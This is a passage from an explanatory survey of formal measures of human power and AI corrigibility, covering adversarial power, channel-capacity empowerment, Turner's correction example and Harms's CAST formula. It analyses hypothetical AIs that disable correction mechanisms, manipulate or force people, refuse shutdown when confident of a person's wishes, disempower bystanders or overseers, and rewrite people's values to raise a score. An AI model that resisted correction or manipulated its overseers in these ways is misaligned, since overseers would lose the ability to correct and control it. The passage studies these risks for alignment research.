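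The constant-sum theorem is unaffected, because it holds for any payoffs. Averaging over a principal's goals is also fine, since there the reward functions only stand for things a person might want. Harris acknowledges the general point but explains that his experiments can ignore it because his agents follow exactly optimal policies, so their reward functions almost always determine what they do. Nobody can assume that about a large AI system trained by trial and error. To compute a principal's POWER alongside such a system, one would have to find out how the system behaves, including in situations its developers have never tested.

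### How much one hostile move could cost

Another approach is to measure how much harm the AI could do if it stopped behaving as expected. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) defines a measure of this kind, called 1-step adversarial power, for teams of artificial agents. Agent $j$'s power over agent $i$ is the reward $i$ can expect if everyone follows their policies, minus the reward $i$ can expect if $j$ makes the single most damaging move available and then goes back to its policy.

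Because the measure is a difference, harm that $j$ can't avoid causing doesn't count. If every action open to $j$ lowers $i$'s score by 10 points, then $j$ has no power over $i$. An AI that is already treating its principal as badly as it can also has zero adversarial power over her, because no other action would harm her more. The measure is therefore informative only alongside a score for how well she is doing.

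Li and Dennis do combine the two. Their agents maximise task reward minus $\lambda$ times the power that others hold over them, where $\lambda$ is the weight given to that power. In one small game, playing X earns 3, but the other player can reduce that to 0. Playing Y always earns 2. X is then worth $3 - 3\lambda$ and Y is worth 2, so an agent should play Y once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/3.

They apply the penalty in every state, including those reachable only through a hostile move. If the penalty applied only at the start, agents would stop guarding against a partner as soon as it had betrayed them. For example, workers might avoid forming an assembly line because any one of them could halt it. After one worker failed, the others would have no reason for caution and would form the line, trusting the worker who had just let them down.

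Li and Dennis prove that, for any $\lambda$, there is an equilibrium in which every agent strikes the best balance between reward and exposure. Nash's theorem doesn't cover this directly, because the penalty makes payoffs depend on whole strategies as well as on the moves played. They get round this with a second game in which, with a small probability, an adversary takes control of one partner for one step. In a game with a single round the equivalence is easy to see. If an agent gets $E$ when its partner behaves as expected and $W$ when the partner does its worst, then

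$$E-\lambda(E-W)=(1-\lambda)E+\lambda W$$

Penalising exposure is the same as expecting betrayal with probability $\lambda$.

This leads to two training methods. Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR) occasionally replaces a partner's move with a hostile one, so that agents learn from it. Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM) calculates at every step how much harm a hostile move would do and subtracts $\lambda$ times that amount from the reward. PRIM needs a simulator that can go back and run a different move, but it doesn't rely on rare hostile moves occurring during training.

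Li and Dennis tested PRIM and SBPR in a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. One cook has onions, the other has tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. The cooks share a pot in the middle, and each also has a private pot further away. If one cook uses the shared pot and the other a private one, they make nine soups, but the cook using the private pot can ruin the other's soup by dropping in the wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they make eight. Agents trained only on task reward earned about 105 points. With $\lambda = 0.25$, agents trained with PRIM earned about 94, but each cook's total power over the other during an episode fell by about 60%. Agents trained with SBPR earned about the same, and power fell by about 45% for one cook and 65% for the other.

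In a second version, the ingredients are chemicals, and mixing them causes an explosion that loses the agents 100,000 points. $\lambda$ was 0.0001, so SBPR inserted a hostile move only about once in 95 episodes. Its agents earned 105 points on average but remained exposed to enormous losses. PRIM's agents gave up about 10% of the reward, which was roughly one soup in nine, as in the first version. The power over each of them fell from more than 100,000 to under 140.

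The tests use two artificial cooks who share a reward, and the measure allows only one hostile step, a limit that Li and Dennis list as something to extend. An AI working against its principal could take more than one. In Harris and Suo's maze, Agent A needs more than one step to close the corridor, so a single hostile move followed by normal behaviour might do Agent H very little harm.

### The expected AI and the worst one

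Suppose again that a principal is trying to match an AI that always shows heads, and that she shows heads too. Her POWER against the AI's actual policy is 1. If the AI switched to tails without warning, she would get 0, so its adversarial power over her is also 1. If she prepared for the worst by choosing at random, she could guarantee herself 1/2 on average. These figures differ because they rest on different assumptions about what the AI will do and whether she can prepare for it.

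The disagreement matters when someone has to choose between arrangements. Suppose a principal who lets an AI run all her affairs attains 0.9 on average if it behaves as expected and 0.1 if it turns on her. If she keeps some of the work for herself, she attains 0.7 and 0.6. Handing everything over therefore scores higher under the expected policy but lower under the worst one. If she weights the worst case by $\lambda$, as Li and Dennis do, keeping some of the work becomes the better choice once $\lambda$ exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29.

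Each score has a weakness. The expected score depends on how accurately the AI's behaviour is predicted, and an AI that behaved well until it had the chance to do otherwise would get an excellent score. The worst-case score needs no prediction, but almost any AI that could help a great deal could also do a great deal of damage. A trustworthy AI and a treacherous one with the same abilities would get the same worst-case score. Turner first considered defining a player's power as her ability to get her way against everyone else's best efforts, but decided that this wasn't right.

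Excessive caution can also undermine cooperation. In *The Price of Paranoia*, Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn to coordinate while their partners are still learning too. Making the agents risk-averse made cooperation break down more easily, because cooperating had more variable results than the safe alternative, even though risk aversion seemed a natural way to protect them from unpredictable partners. These agents are learning programs, not human overseers, but a principal who judged every arrangement by its worst case would have a similar reason to refuse worthwhile help.

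Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham suggest a compromise in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). Their AI chooses actions based on how they affect human power, and its designers could make it assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even minimising human power. The AI would then have a reason to make people less dependent on it while it was still working properly. As with Li and Dennis's $\lambda$, somebody has to decide how large that chance should be.

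## 2020 to 2025: measuring control as information passing from human to machine

POWER and attainable utility both require somebody to decide which goals count. An older measure leaves goals out. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed treating an agent's surroundings as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by acting, and the message arrives as a later state of the world. The more information the channel can carry, the more influence the agent has. They called this quantity, which engineers know as channel capacity, "empowerment". The term "channel-capacity empowerment" distinguishes it from the everyday word.

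### Control in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Write $H(S)$ for the uncertainty about a later state $S$, and $H(S\mid A)$ for what remains once one knows the agent's action $A$. The difference is the mutual information between them. It depends on how often the agent takes each action, so empowerment uses whichever pattern of actions gives the highest value:

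$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)}\;I(A;S\mid s),\qquad I(A;S)=H(S)-H(S\mid A)$$

$A$ can also be a sequence of $n$ actions, with $S$ the state that follows. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that the agent needn't actually follow the pattern that achieves the maximum, which is only used to score the situation.

Suppose a person controls a lamp with a two-way switch. If she picks each position half the time, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether the lamp is on. With a perfect switch, knowing the position removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If the switch produces the opposite result 10% of the time, knowing the position still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and her empowerment is 0.53 bits. If the switch has no effect on the lamp, her empowerment is 0.

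When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. It therefore reflects a large loss of options better than POWER does. If an overseer goes from a thousand lasting outcomes to ten, her empowerment drops from about 10 bits to 3.3, whereas her POWER falls by less than a tenth. But near-duplicate states inflate empowerment as easily as they inflate POWER, since an agent that can reach a hundred almost identical rooms has 6.6 bits of empowerment.

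There is some evidence that people notice how much empowerment they have. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) cites experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high.

### Why the POWER paper uses average value instead

Turner and colleagues considered empowerment and rejected it in an appendix. One of their objections is that the result can depend on how many steps ahead one chooses to look. Suppose a person in a hallway can step into either of two rooms, both of which lead straight back to the hallway. She has 1 bit of empowerment looking one step ahead but none looking two steps ahead, because by then she will be back in the hallway whatever she does. The score keeps alternating between 1 bit and 0 as the number of steps increases. POWER adds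 up rewards along the way, so for a very patient agent it settles at about 0.58.

They also object that empowerment depends only on where the agent ends up. Suppose one café lets a customer choose between two lunches and, separately, between two dinners, while another sells the same meals as two fixed pairs of a lunch and a dinner. She can get either lunch and either dinner at both cafés, so she has 1 bit of empowerment at each meal. But if each meal's payoff is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, she averages 0.67 per meal when she chooses each meal freely and 0.62 when she has to choose a pair.

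Turner and colleagues acknowledge that measuring information about the whole path instead of the endpoint could repair empowerment. The first café would then score 2 bits and the second 1. They preferred POWER because optimal value already fits Markov decision processes, but neither this nor the endpoint problem seems to rule out empowerment.

### A switch that works backwards

A more serious problem is that capacity measures how much influence someone has but not its direction. Suppose the lamp does the opposite of what she asks every time. Anyone who knows the switch's position can still predict the lamp perfectly, so the capacity is a full bit. Now give "on" and "off" independent uniform payoffs, and suppose she trusts the switch:

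| What the lamp does | Capacity in bits | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always what she asks | 1 | 0.67 |
| The opposite 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Ignores the switch | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always the opposite | 1 | 0.33 |

The reversed switch ties for the highest capacity but leaves her worse off than a lamp she can't control at all. If she knew the switch was reversed, she could press the other way and get 0.67 again. Capacity and POWER are both calculated as if she knows this, but attainable utility isn't.

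Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove a general version of this in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They study goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. In their smallest case, a person has two possible goals and reaches whichever one she pursues 90% of the time. If someone swaps the two outcomes, she never reaches her goal, but the outcome still carries 0.9 bits of information about it. Any measure that is unchanged by relabeling goals and outcomes has this problem.

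Capacity also fails as a measure because it leaves out the person's goals. Ruiz-Serra and co-authors imagine a robot that can give a person access to either her four possible goals or a board of seven toggles that she has no use for. With the board, she can use one of the seven toggles or do nothing at each of three steps, so her capacity is 9 bits. With access to her goals, she can go to any one of the four at any of the three steps, or to none, so she has 13 possibilities and a capacity of 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised her capacity would therefore give her the toggles and block her access to all four goals.

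The measures agree fairly well in less extreme cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random situations, each with eight actions and five outcomes, in which every outcome was a possible goal and the person knew the best action for each. Capacity and her average chance of reaching her goal ranked pairs of situations the same way about 79% of the time. But the setup excludes both useless toggles and reversed controls.

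In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) likewise object that capacity ignores people's limited rationality and whether they attain their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that a high score on Heitzig and Potham's measure guarantees some capacity, but not the reverse.

### An AI that would rather not be corrected

In 2021 Turner applied information theory to the narrower question of how much an AI lets people change it. In his small starting example, an AI has ten steps to move among three states, A, B and C, and gets a reward that depends on where it finishes. On its first move it can disable its correction mechanism, which leaves it free to go to any state. If it doesn't, people replace its policy with one that heads for A.

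If the three rewards are independent uniform draws, the AI earns 1/2 on average by accepting correction and 3/4 by disabling the correction mechanism. A is the best destination in only a third of the ways to assign three different rewards to the states, and this fraction shrinks with more states. Even when A is best, the AI gains nothing by accepting correction, because it could disable the mechanism and go to A itself.

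The people in charge presumably want to be able to send the AI to any of the three states, A, B or C. For the AI never to lose by accepting, each state must be at least as good for it as the other two. All three rewards must therefore be equal, which leaves the AI with no reason to choose one state over another.

Designers could instead give the AI extra reward for finishing in a state where people have corrected it. It would then strictly prefer to accept correction. But if people weren't planning to intervene, it would also have a reason to manipulate them into correcting it. Turner concluded that an AI with fixed, consistent preferences over final outcomes can't be corrigible in the way people want.

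The example assumes that the correction people choose doesn't depend on what the AI does beforehand. If it does, an AI may not need to disable anything, because it can steer people towards a correction that suits its original goal.

Turner noted a partial exception in attainable utility preservation, with doing nothing as the baseline. If people would send the AI to A or C when it does nothing, escaping correction changes its abilities a lot and brings a large penalty. The penalty depends on what people were about to do, so the AI's preferences aren't fixed in the way the argument requires. He didn't consider this a solution, since it works only in a fairly narrow range of situations.

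### Counting the ways to change an AI

In the three-state example the AI either accepts correction or doesn't. Turner wanted a number that would be higher for an AI that people could redirect to A or B than for one they could redirect only to A. His measure, which he had drafted in 2020, is the capacity of a channel that runs from the person's policy now to the AI's policy later:

$$\max_{p(\pi^H_t)}\;I\left(\pi^H_t;\pi^{AI}_n\mid s_t,\pi^{AI}_t\right)$$

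Here $\pi^H_t$ is the person's policy at time $t$, and $\pi^{AI}_n$ is the AI's policy at a later time $n$. The maximum covers only policies the person could think of and carry out. The score is 3 bits if she can install any of eight policies and 0 if the AI has locked her out. A fixed rule that makes the AI jump left whenever she jumps left adds nothing to the score, because she affects the AI's actions without changing its policy.

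Turner illustrates the measure with a person and an AI deciding whether to paint a room's walls red or blue. The person can attempt a color, insist on one, or type a new policy for the AI into a terminal. The AI can disable the terminal, persuade her, manipulate her, or force a color. Forcing always works and cancels any policy she was typing. Manipulation has the same effect with some probability. Persuasion overrides an attempt, but she can resist persuasion by insisting.

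An AI that always forces a color, or that disables the terminal immediately, therefore gets the minimum score. The more often manipulation succeeds, the more it lowers the score. If her only options are eight new policies and the AI's manipulation works 40% of the time, her choice gets through 60% of the time, so the score by the next turn is 1.8 bits. Persuasion doesn't lower the score. However, this result depends on rules that already specify which influences she can resist. With a real person, somebody would have to work that out.

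Turner himself listed several flaws in the measure. It counts changes that make no difference, so a person who could make a million different changes to an AI's plans for situations that never arise would have about 20 bits of control. It also ignores how much a correction harms her. Even an AI that kills her just before making the change she asked for can get a high score, because its new policy depends on her request. An AI that installs the opposite of whatever she specifies can also score highly, as with the reversed switch. Turner thought the measure captured part of what people mean by corrigibility, but would be hard to compute and unsafe to use as a target for a capable AI.

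The AI that kills and then obeys shows how power over the AI differs from power over the world. Power over the AI is the ability to change how it behaves, and power over the world is the ability to bring about what one wants, with or without the AI's help. Someone who can rewrite a thermostat's program has complete power over the thermostat but little over anything else. The helpful AI that Turner imagined in 2020, which nobody can modify, gives people a lot of power over the world but none over the AI.

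An overseer probably needs both power over the world and power over the AI. Her power over the world can be high only because the AI is currently helpful, and it can fall because of a flood the AI didn't cause. Her power over the AI is closer to what corrigibility requires, but it is of little use if the AI has already done something irreversible. The two will probably become harder to separate as AIs do more of the work people depend on.

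### Training assistants to increase a person's influence

Researchers who have trained AIs to empower people have mostly aimed to increase people's power over the world. In *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) added a person's empowerment to an assistant's ordinary reward. They hoped to avoid the usual approach of having the assistant guess the person's goal, because it can guess wrong.

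The first test used a grid where four heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. An assistant given two squares as her possible goals freed her every time, and she reached her goal in 2.6 steps on average. When the assistant treated every square as a possible goal, she succeeded only half the time, because it sometimes moved a block onto the goal. With the assistant that maximised empowerment, which had no information about her goal, she always succeeded but needed 4.8 steps.

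Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot, which couldn't see the landing site, shared the controls. Exact empowerment took too long to compute during play, so they substituted the spread of positions the craft reached in ten random continuations. Players landed 33% of the time with a copilot trained using this measure and 17% of the time with one trained without it. The first copilot had learned to steady the craft. Players also rated their control higher with it, at 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but the difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of questions asked.

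The copilot worked only while empowerment made up a small part of its reward. With too much weight on empowerment, the copilot overrode the player, who wanted to land, and hovered instead. This is unsurprising, since a craft can go anywhere while it hovers but not after it lands.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues found a way to use the idea in larger environments. They train one model to predict future states from the person's current action and another to predict them without it. The assistant earns reward when knowing the action improves the prediction. They call the resulting quantity effective empowerment, because it uses the person's actual behavior instead of the pattern of actions that would carry the most information.

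In the cooking game Overcooked, their assistant worked only with a simulated cook, which had learned by imitating people. In a cramped kitchen the pair scored 91, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random, 39 when it inferred the cook's reward and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. The advantage over random action was smaller in two other kitchens, with scores of 72 against 59 in one and 8.4 against 6.0 in the other.

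Myers and colleagues also prove that high effective empowerment guarantees a person some minimum reward on average, assuming that her possible goals cover all the states evenly, that she can eventually reach any state, and that she chooses better actions more often than worse ones. The last assumption rules out someone who trusts a reversed switch.

Using actual behavior makes the measure easier to estimate, but it can miss control that a person has. Someone who always wants the lamp on always presses the switch the same way. Her presses carry no information, so her effective empowerment is 0 even though the switch works perfectly. An assistant trained on this measure could in principle score higher by keeping her undecided. Myers and colleagues raise a related worry about people who choose to have children. A family with a baby has fewer options for holidays, but an assistant should not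 discourage parenthood for that reason.

### A coding assistant that stops early

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. Such assistants often start well but then write something the programmer didn't want. The paper's method, Empower, cuts an existing program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the continuation is. It keeps the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold and trains the assistant to write that much and then stop. The assistant should learn to write the obvious parts and leave the real decisions to the programmer.

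The unpredictability of text is only loosely linked to empowerment. A programmer's next words can't carry more information about the finished program than there is uncertainty about the words themselves, so predictable text must carry little. Unpredictable text can also carry little, since whether she names a variable "count" or "total" may be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does.

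In simulations, another language model played the programmer. Assistants trained with Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% compared with assistants trained on continuations of arbitrary length. Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study in which 18 people each worked on a Python problem for 15 minutes with the Empower assistant and 15 minutes with an untrained model whose suggestions stopped at 20 tokens (word fragments).

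Of the participants, 78% said they would rather use the Empower assistant. They also found it more relevant 61% of the time, but with so few people that could easily be chance. The Empower assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, against 333 from the other model, and its suggestions were about half as long. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other model's, which implies about 17 and 21 accepted suggestions per person. They later deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion with the Empower assistant (9.6 against 12.9).

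The study makes it hard to tell how much of the preference came from empowerment and how much from having a less talkative assistant. In the simulations, Empower beat assistants restricted to short suggestions, so brevity probably doesn't fully explain the preference. But the simulations used a probability threshold of about 80%, which Ellis and colleagues lowered to about 6% for the study with people, after a pilot. The study also measured whether people liked and used the suggestions, not whether they could correct an assistant that had its own aims.

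### When helping one person costs another

All these assistants serve one person with nobody else around. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander. They generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid containing a user, a bystander, some walls and some movable boxes. They trained assistants either to raise the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted a bystander as disempowered if he had less effective empowerment than he would have had with an assistant that acted at random. This happened in the following shares of layouts:

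| What the assistant can do | Raises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the episode. The ability to freeze the bystander mattered most for assistants that inferred the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze him to remove it. The assistants that maximised empowerment already expected him to move at random, so they had less reason to stop him.

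The random assistant is a questionable baseline. In one layout the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the trained assistant left him there. He counts as disempowered because random moves would sometimes have freed him, although he would have been just as stuck without an assistant.

An overseer may well be in the bystander's position. If a company trains an assistant to help its customers, the assistant learns to increase the customers' influence, not that of the staff who are supposed to monitor and correct it. Yang and colleagues tried training an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased his empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected significantly less reward as a result. The sum gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues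 have no general rule for choosing the weights.

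## 2024: Max Harms's formula for power as values acting through choices

Channel capacity ignores what a person wants, so a reversed switch can score as highly as a working one. In June 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed a formula that accounts for those wants. In his view, someone has power over a part of the world if her values shape it through her actions. A person who gets what she wants whatever she does has no power in this sense, and neither does a person whose choices don't depend on what she wants.

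The formula comes from a series of essays that opens with *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024). CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target", Harms's proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal. He describes the mathematics as "a fake framework" for toy problems, and later added a note that it "failed catastrophically". The measure of power is still worth studying because it gets several cases right that the earlier measures get wrong.

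### Values, actions and everything else

Harms starts with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. His graph has four parts:

- Values are what a person, whom he calls Alice, cares about.
- Actions are what she deliberately does.
- The domain is the part of the world in question, such as her diet or whether Bob likes her.
- The environment is everything that comes before her values, including her genes and any brainwashing.

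The environment affects the other three. Alice's values affect her actions, and her actions affect the domain. Another arrow runs directly from her values to the domain, because her values can also influence it without deliberate action. For example, somebody might take away a plate of broccoli after seeing her grimace at it. The AI's policy counts as part of the environment, so it helps determine how the domain responds to her.

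Harms assumes that in any environment, Alice has at least a tiny chance of holding any given values, and that whatever her values, she has at least a tiny chance of taking any given action. This lets him consider what would happen if Alice wanted something else in the same environment, which matters because people can have power over things they don't care about. Alice may not care what color her front door is, but if it would be red whenever she wanted it red, she has power over its color.

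The environment has to stay the same while Alice's values vary. Harms imagines an AI that generates a random number, then uses it to choose both what to pursue and what to make Alice want. Her values would always match the AI's efforts, but only because both came from the same number. With the number fixed, the AI would pursue the same thing even if Alice wanted something else, so the two would no longer match.

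### The swap

Harms first tried to measure Alice's power by comparing how well things go for her when she acts with how well they go when she does nothing. He gave this up because of a counterexample in which an AI reads her body language, waits until she takes any action, and then rearranges the world to suit her. Alice scores very highly because acting gets her everything she wants, even though it makes no difference which action she takes.

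His final version brings in a second set of values. Alice has values $v$, and $v'$ is another set drawn at random from a fixed distribution $Q$. Alice chooses an action as someone with values $v$ would. The world then responds to that action, but as if the person who took it held $v'$. Finally, $v$ scores the result. From this Harms subtracts the score that $v$ would give if the action had come from $v'$ as well:

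$$\text{localPower}(x,v)=\mathbb{E}\left[v(d)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[v(d')\right]$$

$$\text{where}\quad v'\sim Q,\quad a\sim P(A\mid x,v),\quad d\sim P(D\mid x,v',a),\quad a'\sim P(A\mid x,v'),\quad d'\sim P(D\mid x,v',a')$$

Here $x$ is the environment, $a$ and $a'$ are actions, and $d$ and $d'$ are the resulting states of the domain. The symbol $\sim$ means "drawn from", and $P$ gives the probabilities of actions and results.

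In both terms the world responds to a person with values $v'$, so the terms differ only in whose values determined the action. Harms thinks of the swap as checking whether the world would still look good to Alice if her action had been a mistake. An AI that follows her instructions would still do what she asked. An AI that ignores her instructions and reads her mind would serve $v'$ in both terms, so the difference would be zero.

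This is called local power because it applies to one environment and one set of values. To get Alice's power in that environment, Harms averages over the values she might have had:

$$\text{power}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\left[\text{localPower}(x,v)\right]$$

### Queen Alice's dinner

In Harms's main example, Alice is a queen with many servants, and the domain is her diet. She values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, on a scale from −100 to 100. Under $Q$, each food's value is a whole number on that scale, with every number equally likely. Alice orders her favorite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants don't notice her body language and aren't very competent. They bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time.

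Pizza reaches the table with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.645. Cake and broccoli each arrive with probability 0.1775. The first term is therefore

$$0.645\times 80+0.1775\times 10-0.1775\times 50=44.5$$

The subtracted term assumes someone with random values, who is equally likely to end up with any of the three foods. The average value of the foods to Alice is (80 + 10 − 50)/3, or about 13.3, so her local power is 44.5 − 13.3, or about 31.

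If the servants always bring what she orders, the first term rises to 70 and her local power to about 57 (Harms gives about 56). She falls short of the full 80 only because she sometimes orders the wrong thing.

Now suppose the servants read her body language perfectly and bring her favorite food regardless of what she orders, so Alice eats pizza every night. But in the first term, the servants are reading the body language of someone with values $v'$, whose favorite could be any of the three foods. The first term drops to 13.3, the same as the subtracted term, so Alice's local power is 0.

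One of Harms's readers worried that if some requests are easier to satisfy than others, an AI might push people into making the easy ones, for example by getting Alice to order pizza every time. Harms replied that this would also leave her with no power. If she has to order pizza whatever her values are, the same order goes into both terms of the subtraction. With reliable servants, both terms are 80, so the difference is zero.

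The table adds one case that Harms doesn't discuss, in which the servants always bring one of the two foods she didn't order, chosen at random.

| Alice's situation | First term | Subtracted term | Local power | What her dinners are worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable servants | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31 | 44.5 |
| Reliable servants | 70 | 13.3 | 57 | 70 |
| Servants read her and ignore orders | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 | 80 |
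| She is forced to order pizza | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Servants never bring what she orders | −15 | 13.3 | −28 | −15 |

Alice eats best in the two situations where she has no power. Unlike channel capacity, Harms's formula gives the disobedient servants in the last row a negative value, because it is based on the orders Alice actually gives and scores the result by what she actually wants.

When the servants respond only to her orders, her local power in this example is the product of three numbers. She is 85 percentage points more likely to order her favorite than to order either of the other foods. The unreliable servants are 55 points more likely to bring what she ordered than to bring either alternative. And she values pizza 66.7 more than the average food. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.55 by 66.7 gives 31 again. Weakening the link between her values and her orders therefore reduces her power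 as much as weakening the link between her orders and her dinner by the same proportion. With reliable servants, her local power would fall from 57 to 28 if an AI replaced her order with "pizza" half the time.

### Does reading her mind really leave her powerless?

Harms says Alice isn't in control of the servants who read her mind, though she might reasonably prefer them because they never bring her broccoli by mistake. In an exchange with Seth Herd, another AI alignment researcher, he imagined an AI that uses tiny machines to read a person's innermost desires and arranges the world accordingly. If that AI was confident that it knew her wishes better than she did, it wouldn't shut down when she told it to. Herd granted that he wouldn't mind an AI doing what he wanted instead of what he said, as long as it was right about what he wanted. But he doubted that this would help much in practice,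 because most of the difficulty is in specifying "what I want" correctly.

This seems to be the best argument for the swap. While the servants read Alice correctly, ignoring her orders does her no harm. But if they start to misread her, she can't correct them, because they no longer listen to her orders. A measure of an overseer's control should reflect that before anything goes wrong.

The swap requires a line between actions and everything else that reveals a person's values. Another reader asked why an AI should disregard thoughts. Harms conceded that "ignore" might be the wrong word, but said that people need room to think before they direct an AI, and that he would worry about controlling one that responded to the words in his head. A diary is harder to classify. Harms asked Herd whether an AI should listen to what its principal writes in one, and the same question applies to his own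 formula. An AI that follows the diary gives her power if writing in it counts as an action, but none if the writing counts as a side effect of her values, like body language. Eye movements wouldn't count as actions for most people, but they have to for a paralyzed person who communicates with them.

The formula also has a gap at an earlier step, between a person's values and her orders. Suppose that an AI reads Alice's mind and then moves her hand so that she always orders whatever she would like best. Her orders now reflect her values perfectly, and reliable servants carry them out, so her local power rises from 57 to 67. It would rise by the same amount if the AI had prevented her mistakes just by reminding her what was on the menu. The formula depends only on the probability of each order given her values, so it can't distinguish helping her choose from choosing for her. Forcing everyone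 to order pizza scores zero because the pressure ignores what they want, but pressure tailored to each person's wishes can get the maximum score unless someone first decides that orders made this way don't count as the person's own.

### Why the distribution of values has to be fixed

Harms rejects the obvious choice for $Q$, the real probabilities of Alice's having various values, because an AI can change those probabilities. Suppose Alice either values pizza at 80 and broccoli at −50 or has the opposite tastes, and she always orders and gets the food she prefers. The formula gives her power only when $v$ and $v'$ differ, because otherwise the swap changes nothing. If she is 99% likely to prefer pizza, two independent draws differ only about 2% of the time, and her average power is about 2.6. An AI that scrambled her tastes until both were equally likely would raise it to 65.

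Harms remarks that it would be "a really bad idea" to design an AI that makes people's values more random. An AI could also have an incentive to make them less random. If the world tends to frustrate people, so that their power is negative, the AI could raise the score to zero by making everyone want the same thing. Then $v'$ would always equal $v$, so under the formula Alice could never have chosen differently, and no choice would affect the score.

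Harms therefore fixes $Q$ in advance, so the AI can't raise the score simply by making particular values more or less common. This removes one incentive to tamper with Alice's values, but it doesn't protect them, because her power is an average over values she might have had and doesn't depend on which ones she actually has. If an AI found it easier to make Alice effective after rewriting her values, this measure would not penalize the rewriting.

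In the dinner example, $Q$ could be uniform because there were only about eight million possible sets of values. In most real situations there are infinitely many, and no uniform distribution covers them all. Harms proposes weighting value functions in inverse proportion to their complexity, which he calls a somewhat arbitrary solution.

Weighting value functions by simplicity may reduce how much near-identical rooms inflate POWER. Value functions that give each room an unrelated number take a long time to describe, so they should get little weight. Most of the weight would go to value functions that treat the rooms alike, so adding rooms would increase Alice's power only slightly. How well this works depends on the language used to measure complexity.

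The same weighting suits people poorly because their values are complicated. An AI could get a good score by making Alice very effective at pursuing simple goals that she doesn't have, such as getting as much pizza as possible, while doing less for the complicated goals she does have, such as planning a dinner that won't remind her mother of the divorce.

Harms also puts all value functions on the same bounded scale. Otherwise, as with Turner's averages over goals, the values with the largest numbers would dominate. He doesn't stretch each function to fill the scale, because putting Alice's pizza at 100 and her broccoli at −100 would assume that food was all she cared about. Someone with mild preferences, who gives the three foods 10, 5 and 0, has a local power of only about 4 with the same reliable servants, because less is at stake for her. Averaging over $Q$ removes these differences between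 people. The queen's power, as opposed to her local power, is about 43 with reliable servants and about 23 with unreliable ones.

### The formula beside POWER

This formula is mathematically similar to POWER, since both take a distribution over possible goals and average how well a person would do by each. Harms doesn't present his formula as a version of Turner's, though. In *0. CAST* he names Turner among several people who heavily influenced his thinking about corrigibility, and he lists the POWER paper among works he has at least skimmed. His long review of earlier writing covers four of Turner's online essays about corrigibility but doesn't discuss POWER. His favorite of the four is about measuring how much people can change an AI's policy, and he says it prompted many of his own ideas.

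Turner and colleagues assume that the agent acts optimally. Harms instead uses what a person would probably do, as does the remedy that Turner and colleagues propose. When the AI changes the lock on a person's door to one of 1,000 codes, her POWER stays at 2/3, but her power by Harms's formula falls from 1/6 to 1/6,000. Harms made a related objection to Turner's measure of control over an AI's policy, using a reader's example in which a person could reprogram the AI by typing a secret password but doesn't know the password. A measure that takes the best case over all her possible policies might still count her as in control, though Turner's restriction to policies she could think of should exclude typing the correct password.

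Because the formula uses Alice's probable behavior, somebody has to predict how she would act, including under values she has never held. Harms says that $P$ can represent either our beliefs about how the world works or the AI's. If it represents the AI's, errors in those beliefs can make the score wrong. For example, an AI that wrongly believed Alice could operate a complicated control panel would think it had empowered her by installing one.

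The two formulas also subtract different things. POWER leaves out only the reward for the present state, whereas Harms removes whatever Alice could have expected if someone else's values had guided the choice. For a person who chooses perfectly in a world that responds only to her actions, with independent rewards between 0 and 1, the results are as follows:

| Lasting outcomes to choose from | POWER | Harms's power |
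|---|---|---|
| 1 (a dead end) | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
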